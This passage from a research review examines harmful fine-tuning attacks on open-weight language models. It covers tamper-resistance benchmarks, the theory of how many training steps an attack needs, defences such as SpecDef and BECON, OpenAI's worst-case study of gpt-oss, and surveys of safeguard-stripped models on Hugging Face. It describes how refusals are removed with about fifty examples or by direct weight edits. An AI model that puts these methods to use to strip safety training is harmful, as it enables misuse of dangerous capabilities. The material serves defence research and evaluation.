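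TAR's average safety score of 0.917 means the model correctly answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions. A model that knew nothing could still get 25% by guessing, so the scoring program probably marked many of TAR's answers wrong because they were unreadable or in the wrong form. TamperTest counts those failures as safety on the biology test and as incapacity on the others. Hossain and colleagues also found that the TAR model had lost much of its ability before any attack, so its last place reflects the damage done by the defence more than how quickly harmful fine-tuning overcomes it.

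### Is the score stable?

Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that the TRI reflects properties of the model rather than the attack's settings. They note that the top three models did consistently well under all four attacks, and that changing the batch size had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they tested this way. It scored 0.314 with batches of eight and 0.292 with batches of four, a difference of 0.022, which they compare with the whole ranking's range of 0.145 to 0.358.

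That comparison supports broad distinctions, such as the one between Phi-3 and TAR, but not the order in the middle of the table. Third and fifth place are only 0.005 apart. If the other scores stayed the same, using the batch size of four would move undefended Llama 3.1 from just above the circuit-breaking model to just below it. Oddly, the model appeared less resistant with batches of four, even though the attack used half as many examples over the same number of steps.

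The small number of test questions also adds uncertainty. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. An error of that size changes the combined score by about 0.03 for a model with a capability of 0.6. Averaging over the run does little to reduce this error because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, but some of it should cancel when comparing two models that answer the same questions.

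These uncertainties matter most for the claim that latent adversarial training does better than no defence. The defended model scores only 0.005 better than the undefended baseline, a difference well within the effect of batch size. Part of that difference may also come from the original models, because the baseline is Llama 3.1 and the defended model is based on Llama 3. A matched comparison would need an undefended Llama 3 8B.

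Dahlgren and Muhamed did not vary the length of the attack, the setting that reverses the ranking in the example of A and B. They could use their existing results to check whether the order of the models changes when each model's average is calculated at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 steps. Very early failures would still be hard to see. In the attacks by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, nine defended Llama models passed the 60% threshold within about 70 steps at their most vulnerable learning rates, before TamperTest would have taken its first measurement during training.

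## Theory of how many training steps an attack needs

No experiment can rule out an attack that needs fewer training steps, so a defender who wants a guaranteed minimum needs a proof. Rosati and colleagues, whose attack brought the filtered model to 60% in 126 steps, treat defences against harmful fine-tuning as attempts to slow training, and use optimisation theory to work out how much a defender can slow it.

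### Curvature and the smoothness constant

Gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeats one update:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate. Imagine the loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The gradient is the slope at the current position, and curvature is how quickly the slope changes from one position to the next. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the opposite side. The attacker then has to take short steps, even if there is a long way to go along the valley floor.

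The smoothness constant, L, limits the curvature of the loss. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d. (L is unrelated to the losses L_s, L_c and L_h used earlier.) The standard choice of learning rate is 1/L. Above 2/L, training can diverge, meaning the loss grows instead of shrinking. A defender who makes L 100 times larger therefore makes the largest safe learning rate 100 times smaller.

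Rosati and colleagues give two formulas for the number of steps, k. In both, D is the distance from the released weights to the point where training would settle. The first formula applies to any smooth loss and counts the steps until the gradient is no larger than ε:

k = (L × D ÷ ε)².

The second applies to a convex loss, which has the shape of a bowl with no separate valleys, and to Nesterov's accelerated method, a faster version of gradient descent. It counts the steps until the loss is within ε of its minimum:

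k = √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε) − 1.

If the defender multiplies L by 100 and nothing else changes, the number of steps grows by a factor of 10,000 under the first formula and about 10 under the second. An attack that took 50 steps on the undefended model would then take 500,000 steps under the first formula and about 500 under the second, so only the first increase would be a serious obstacle.

### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

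A formula limits an attacker only if every successful attack needs at least the number of steps it gives. Rosati and colleagues call both of their formulas lower bounds, but they prove only how many steps are enough.

1. At a learning rate of 1/L, a step from a point with gradient length g lowers the loss by at least g² ÷ 2L.
2. The total drop can't exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the minimum. After k steps, the smallest gradient so far therefore satisfies g² ≤ 2LΔ ÷ k.
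3. Smoothness implies that Δ is at most LD² ÷ 2, so g ≤ LD ÷ √k.
4. With k = (LD ÷ ε)², the right-hand side equals ε.

An attacker who takes that many steps is guaranteed to reach the target, but the proof does not rule out reaching it much sooner. The second formula comes from a similar guarantee about the remaining loss.

Step 2 also gives a smaller sufficient number of training steps, 2LΔ ÷ ε², which grows with L instead of L². If a defence leaves the model's outputs unchanged, the starting loss stays the same, and so does Δ. Multiplying L by 100 then multiplies this sufficient number by only 100, so the factor of 10,000 is too pessimistic for the attacker even as a guarantee.

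In one dimension, an attack can take a single step however large L is. If the loss is ½Lx², the gradient is Lx, and one step at a learning rate of 1/L moves x to x − x = 0, the minimum. High curvature slows gradient descent only when the attacker also has to move the parameters in a much flatter direction.

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any training algorithm, even one that uses every derivative of the loss, there is some smooth loss on which it needs at least a constant times L²D² ÷ ε² steps to bring the gradient down to ε. This lower bound grows at the same rate as the first formula. For the second formula, no method can guarantee better than square-root growth on all convex losses.

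These results concern the hardest loss function of each kind, constructed to make the algorithm take as many steps as possible. An attacker has a particular model and set of harmful examples, and can study both before choosing an algorithm. Nobody has shown that a defended language model's loss is close to the hardest case.

The number of steps needed also falls as the loss becomes smoother. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) studies deterministic methods that use only gradients. If the only assumption is that the gradient changes smoothly, making the target ε ten times smaller multiplies the worst-case number of steps by 100. If the curvature also changes smoothly, the paper's lower bound grows by a factor of about 52, and for arbitrarily smooth losses it grows by about 40.

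Even if a lower bound applied to a real model, it would count the steps until the gradient is small or the loss is near its minimum, whereas an attack succeeds as soon as the model passes a harmfulness threshold. A model may start fulfilling harmful requests long before it has finished learning the attacker's examples, so an attack may need fewer steps than the bound.

### SpecDef

The first formula suggests that a defender can slow an attacker down by increasing D or by increasing the curvature, L. Rosati and colleagues settle on curvature. They reject increasing D because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to move it further away didn't work. They also reject trapping the model in a bad valley, because such valleys are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can carry the model out of them.

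Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), changes the singular values of the model's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions. They prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the product of a singular value of one weight matrix and factors that depend on the rest of the network and the data. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α and makes an offsetting change so that the model's answers stay the same. In most tests, it changed 25 singular values in each of five layers. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds.

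SpecDef is meant to leave the attacker without a usable learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10^-6 because the updates are too small. If SpecDef makes training diverge at every higher rate, ordinary fine-tuning fails. With α as high as a billion, the model's scores on four general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with harmful questions and answers and stopped each run when the harmfulness score passed 60% or the model's perplexity doubled. The table gives averages over three runs at the lowest learning rate, 10^-6.

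| Multiplier α | Steps until the run stopped | Harmfulness at the end | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 293 | 62% | none |
| 1,000 | 33 | 67% | at least one |
| 10,000 | 13 | 62% | at least one |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4% | all |

With a multiplier of a million, the defence worked at all five learning rates tested. With a multiplier of 1,000, the attack reached a high harmfulness score about nine times faster than on the undefended model, although at least one of the three models was damaged. The same thing happened with a 20-billion-parameter model and LoRA. At one learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average run from 580 steps to 16 and the final score was still 67%, while a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge.

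Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration. The attacks use an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the size of each weight's update during training, and the researchers explain that larger gradients can speed up learning until the steps become unstable. They intend SpecDef only for multipliers high enough to cause divergence. But the step-count formulas don't describe these experiments. They predict that training gets steadily slower as L grows, whereas in the tests it got faster and then broke down. The ten steps in the last row are the time training took to collapse, not the number of steps a successful attack needs.

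Three optimisers that take curvature into account didn't get around SpecDef either. The most effective, Muon, made progress in some runs with a multiplier of 10,000 but diverged in every run with 100,000. SpecDef also prevented an image generator from relearning to produce nudity. Its main drawback for honest users is that it blocks training on harmless data too, so it fails the trainability condition.

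### What it costs to undo SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their method. Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs must do so through the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can reduce the effect of the multiplier to its k-th root, but must then train a model about k times as large.

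Doubling the size of the model, for example, reduces a multiplier of a million to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the multiplier to 100. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to k, but the defender has to square the multiplier to make the attacker double k. Raising the multiplier from a million to a billion, the largest value tested, increases the required k by only about half.

The measured increases in memory and time are modest. With every layer of a 360-million-parameter model protected, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times larger for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times larger for a million and 10 times larger for ten million. At a multiplier of ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a sixfold increase in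 memory would exclude many attackers, but not a company or a government.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with one protected layer, the enlarged model exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio in 30 to 130 steps, about as quickly as an unprotected model. The attacker needs more computation and expertise but no additional harmful examples, so SpecDef leaves an informed attacker's data budget unchanged.

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef can stop someone from removing a model's safeguards by accident, and may deter attackers with little skill or money. It offers no security against a well-resourced attacker, so Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to hardware controls and cryptography instead. This limit applies to defences that work by slowing training, but not to filtering the pretraining data, which changes what the model knows.

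### Condition numbers and flat regions

The one-dimensional example suggests a better measure than L. The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, so it is high when the landscape is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, a classical result is that after t steps

(remaining distance)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (starting distance)².

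This guarantees that the squared distance halves within 69 steps when κ = 100 and within 6,931 steps when κ = 10,000. Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a defender should make κ as large as possible for harmful data, and tested the idea on linear models and image classifiers.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that this inequality, too, is only an upper limit on the remaining distance. If the limit falls slowly, the actual distance may still fall quickly. They derive a limit in the other direction, which has the form

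remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(k × steps) × starting loss − progress term,

where both losses are measured above the minimum and k is 1 or 3 depending on the learning rate. The progress term is a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's path, and it grows with the learning rate. To keep the remaining loss high, the defender needs a large κ and also small gradients, which means placing the model in a flat region of the harmful loss.

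This inequality does restrict an attacker, unlike the two formulas from Rosati and colleagues, but the defender can't use it to calculate a minimum number of steps in advance. The progress term depends on every gradient the attacker will encounter, while the defender can flatten the loss landscape only around the released weights. If the progress term is large enough, the right-hand side becomes negative and the inequality is trivially true. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and updates computed from the whole dataset at once, but neither assumption holds when attackers fine-tune language models.

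Nguyen and colleagues built a defence called BECON on this analysis. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also tries to reduce how much a small step towards harmful answers would lower the harmful loss, much as Booster does, and to increase κ. Calculating κ for a language model takes too much computation, so BECON divides each batch of harmful examples into small groups, compares the sizes of their gradients, and increases the largest and decreases the smallest.

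The open-weight attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on only harmful data. A classifier checked the model's answers to 699 harmful questions, and the table gives the share it marked as harmful.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| Vaccine | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
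| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

With BECON, more than a quarter of the answers were harmful after 20 epochs, and about half were after 50. An evaluator who stopped at ten epochs would have missed this and concluded that BECON works very well. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect: the share of harmful answers was 1% at a rate of 10^-5, 34% at 5 × 10^-5 and 48% at 10^-4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, as one would expect from their inequality.

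How much BECON slows the attack is unclear, because these tests don't include an undefended model for comparison. The benefit of the larger condition number is also hard to see here, since Booster doesn't use one and did slightly better than BECON at every training length in the table except five epochs. The evidence for it is stronger in simulated fine-tuning services, where a fifth of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful. When the rest were mathematics problems, a model with standard safety training gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time after fine-tuning. Adding only the condition-number component reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the flat region reduced it to 10.4%, and the full method reduced it to 3.7%.

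The results at 20 epochs originally came from a single random seed, and RepNoise looked much better than BECON. When Nguyen and colleagues ran three seeds, RepNoise scored 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. BECON had the lower, and therefore better, average, which reversed the order. RepNoise's results had been similarly erratic when Qi and colleagues shuffled the attack data.

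Two smaller experiments used few harmful examples. In the first, BECON's score stayed below 6% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples at every setting tried, but the learning rates went no higher than 10^-5, a range in which BECON had also resisted LoRA. The second applied BECON's components to a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Relearning from 60 samples raised the WMDP-Bio score to 63% with ordinary unlearning and to 36% with BECON's components added.

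### From steps to distinct examples

None of these formulas includes the number of examples. They describe how quickly training can fit a given dataset, whether it contains ten examples or 10,000. Because an attacker can reuse examples, even a proven minimum number of steps wouldn't imply a minimum data budget. But an attack that needs n distinct examples takes at least n ÷ b steps if each step uses a batch of b.

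A theory of the data budget has to explain how many examples it takes to change the model's behaviour on requests it hasn't seen. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, come closest. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. The model has to compress three datasets: the pretraining text, the much smaller safety-training data and a still smaller set of new examples. Ji and colleagues prove that as the new set grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the older ones, and that, up to a constant factor,

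loss of fit to safety data = (size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data) × loss of fit to pretraining data.

If the pretraining text were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model would lose its safety training roughly 10,000 times as fast as its general knowledge. This fits the finding that a small attack can remove a model's refusals while leaving its test scores almost unchanged.

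The theorem compares two rates but doesn't give the number of examples at which safety fails, which Ji and colleagues leave to future work. Their proof also assumes a statistical distribution of the data that they say needs checking. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while an attacker trains on the harmful examples last and can repeat them. It also accounts for the size of the new dataset but not its harmfulness, so it can't explain why ten harmful examples did more damage to Llama-2 than a large collection of ordinary instructions.

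The experiments trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but fell faster and ended up less safe. The formula doesn't obviously predict this, since more safety data makes the ratio smaller. Larger models and models with more pretraining also lost safety faster at first, and the pretraining result agrees with the formula. The smallest attack used 100 examples, so the experiments don't show how few examples are enough to cause damage.

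The definition of knowledge removal that Deeb and Roger use implies a simple lower bound on the data an attack needs. If the weights contain no information about 500 unrelated facts, and each of the attacker's examples contains one fact, the model needs at least 500 examples to relearn them all, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. No similar argument works for a refusal safeguard, because it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

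## Assessments by developers and evidence from released models

Experiments give only upper bounds on the number of harmful examples an attack needs, and no proof establishes the minimum. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can avoid this problem by assuming that attackers will remove the safeguards and measuring what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025.

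### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The smallest such budget, $1 million, is 5,000 times the $200 budget with which Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023.

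The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts at a task more likely. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. To make it better at biology, they added published and internal biology questions, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and practice searching the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and gave it access to a command line and a web browser.

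They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The cyber training achieved little, and the model stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and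 adding web search. Neither helped with the cyber tests, where the original model had never refused.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to the company's decision to release the model. The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because the researchers didn't give those models the same training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison with o3 could understate the risk, because better data, better tools or further pretraining might have made gpt-oss more capable.

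METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But OpenAI did not publish the criteria for its High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the retrained model came to High.

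### Fixing the budget instead of the outcome

A break point fixes the outcome, a model that is harmful but still capable, and asks for the smallest budget that produces it. OpenAI fixed the budget and looked for the worst outcome. In the notation used for the break point, with D(r) as the model's dangerous ability after attack recipe r, it tried to estimate

A(C) = max { D(r) : r ∈ R, c(r) ≤ C },

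where C is the most the attacker can spend. With C at a million dollars or more, it makes no difference whether ten examples or 10,000 would undo the refusals, because the attacker can afford either.

Like measuring a break point, this method makes a model look safer than it is when testing is limited. Each recipe researchers try gives only a lower bound on A(C), because a better recipe might produce a more dangerous model.

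The two methods are useful at different stages of a release decision. If a model would be acceptably safe without safeguards, the developer doesn't need to know how hard they are to remove. If it would be too dangerous, the developer has to keep the weights private or show that removing the safeguards takes more resources than attackers have, so the break point matters. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level. They suggest that developers will then need new approaches, such as training that stops users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

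OpenAI's conclusion also depended on which models were available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview about a newer study of open-weight models, biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says these models have capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models and calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". A favourable comparison with o3 therefore helps little in judging a model released in late 2026.

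### Other developers and the attackers they assume

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported fine-tuning attacks before release. The paper examined the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations. The nine reports other than gpt-oss's did not mention such attacks, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist harmful fine-tuning.

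*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

The Chinese developer Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine, has since endorsed worst-case testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI produced with the organisation Concordia AI, calls tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated a later model, GLM-5.3, before Z.AI published its weights. Those evaluations may have included fine-tuning attacks, but the description of the release doesn't mention any.

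The framework divides attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on existing tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain all its weights
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to those of the developer's own team

Apart from the single machine, these definitions set no limit on money, computation or data, so a developer can't use them to decide whether resistance to 500 steps is enough. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the think tank CFG, argues that developers have no shared standards for deciding whether to release such a model. OpenAI's seven-figure sum is more definite, but it is one company's assumption about one model.

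### The safety gap by model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also compared models with and without safeguards, but with a much smaller attack. They used LoRA to fine-tune models from two families on 51 harmful examples, for no more than 24 steps at batch size 16. They then estimated

dangerous ability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered.

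The safety gap is a model's dangerous ability after the attack minus its dangerous ability before it. The table gives the biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models. The last column shows the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, as rated by another model.

| Parameters | WMDP-Bio accuracy after | Requests answered, before → after | Dangerous ability, before → after | Safety gap | Answer quality, before → after |
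|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 | 80% → 58% |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 | 89% → 74% |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 | 97% → 84% |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 | 97% → 92% |

The attack changed WMDP-Bio accuracy by at most one percentage point, so almost all of the gap comes from the loss of refusals. The same 51 examples were enough for models that differ in size by a factor of about 400. Larger models need more computation per step, but there is no evidence in these results that they need more harmful data.

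Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. That is broadly true, although in the Llama 3 family it dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests before the attack. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family had a negative gap. It answered 74% of the requests before the attack and 51% afterwards. A model with no safety training would have no gap but could still be very dangerous, so dangerous ability after the attack is a better guide for a release decision. That ability rose with every increase in size for Llama 3, and for Qwen2.5 it rose from 0.23 in the smallest model to about 0.77 in the two largest.

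Whether these attacks count as successful depends on how an evaluator measures general ability. If the attacked model must keep 90% of its original score, every attack in the table meets the threshold on WMDP-Bio accuracy, but only the attack on the largest model meets it on the quality of trivia answers.

The product is also a rough measure. A model that guessed every answer and never refused would score 0.25. The WMDP questions are harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

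Two other methods worked without any harmful answers. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 examples with safe answers, many of them refusals, raised the share of dangerous requests it answered to 74%, about the same as fine-tuning on harmful examples did. Editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, with no training, raised the share to 98% and left the quality of the trivia answers almost unchanged. An attacker trying to remove ordinary refusals may therefore have no reason to collect harmful examples.

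### Is harmful data scarce?

Attackers who want examples of ordinary harmful requests can get thousands of them for almost nothing from public research collections. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models, identified 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. A defence that raises the number of harmful examples needed from 50 to 5,000 may therefore require more computation from the attacker but hardly any more work to find data.

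Training data for specialised knowledge is harder to obtain. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's computing resources, yet they say they may have underestimated the danger, first because their training sets were small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. They say that collecting such data takes careful work by experts, and that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology datasets. Data seems to have limited this attack more than computation did, but this rests on the researchers' judgement, since they did not repeat the training with more data to measure the effect.

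The same study shows that reducing the amount of text on a subject in pretraining doesn't always help. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. A model can presumably still learn a fact from half as many documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter tried to remove the relevant documents entirely.

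Filtering may also work less well in other kinds of model, such as protein models and others trained mainly on biological data. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering reduced the targeted abilities in such models and left others largely intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The institute notes that undoing filtering often takes much more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining, and that the effort needed to remove those later safeguards varies and is not always clear.

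### Altered models in circulation

People have published thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported finding about 7,000 on Hugging Face by searching for two words that their makers commonly put in the names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more by examining over 700,000 language models on the site. 10a Labs separated the original altered models from compressed copies, which people make so that a model will run on ordinary computers.

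| Source | Date or period | Models included | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | November 2025 | search results for two common labels | about 7,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | up to March 2025 | altered models of any kind | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | compressed copies | 8,164 |

The totals differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A keyword search can include several copies of one model and miss altered models with other names. 10a Labs used a language model to classify its search results and did not check the classifications by hand. A label also doesn't prove that a model has lost its safeguards. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj in which 8,608 altered models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

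These counts show that removal is common, but they can't be used to estimate a break point. People publish successful attacks and rarely publish failed ones, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each published model. The listings also don't record what the attempts required. In the 10a Labs survey, 21% of the original models had no information about the method used, and many others came from direct edits to the weights, where a count of training examples doesn't apply. The counts also don't test defences such as TAR and RepNoise, because most of the altered models began with ordinary safety training.

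Changes over time are better evidence of what limits attackers. Until November 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the average rose to about 338. The number of people who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The jump suggests that lack of expertise had held back more people than lack of data or computation, although other things also changed, including the supply of new models to alter.

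Journalists at the Financial Times used the same tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The tool's creator told them he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### A cost that only one person has to pay

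Anyone who publishes an altered model spares everyone else the cost of making it. The cost for each user is

cost per user = (cost of the attack ÷ number of users) + cost of downloading and running the model.

The altered models that Lin and colleagues found had an average of 15,461 downloads each. If each download is one user, a $200 attack costs 1.3 cents per user. A defence that made the attack ten times as expensive would raise this to 13 cents, and even a million-dollar attack would cost about $65 per user. These figures are illustrative, because one person may download a model many times and a few very popular models raise the average.

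A defence for an open-weight model must therefore take more resources to break than anyone willing to publish the result would spend, not just more than a typical attacker would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but lack of skill offers little protection once someone else has removed them and published the model. The publisher may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains a model extensively for its own work and then releases the weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded attackers who build on such a release.

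With a fine-tuning service, the company keeps the retrained weights. A customer who removes the safeguards can't publish a copy, so each user who wants an unsafe model generally has to repeat the attack, and the company can close the accounts of those who do. Needing a given number of harmful examples to undo safety training therefore gives more protection when a company sells access than when it releases weights.

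The largest models need expensive hardware to run, even when someone else has altered and shared them. This may be why 41% of the models in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. Someone who spent a million dollars on making a model more dangerous might prefer to keep it private. The counts of altered models mostly cover models with refusals removed, and they don't show that anyone has published a model with dangerous knowledge restored at great expense. RAND's Guerra points out that even with such a model, a person planning a biological attack would have to obtain materials and then make, test and release the agent.

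Deleting an altered model from the site where it first appeared does little to reverse the attack. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, often on other people's accounts. Three accounts had produced 52% of all the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate.
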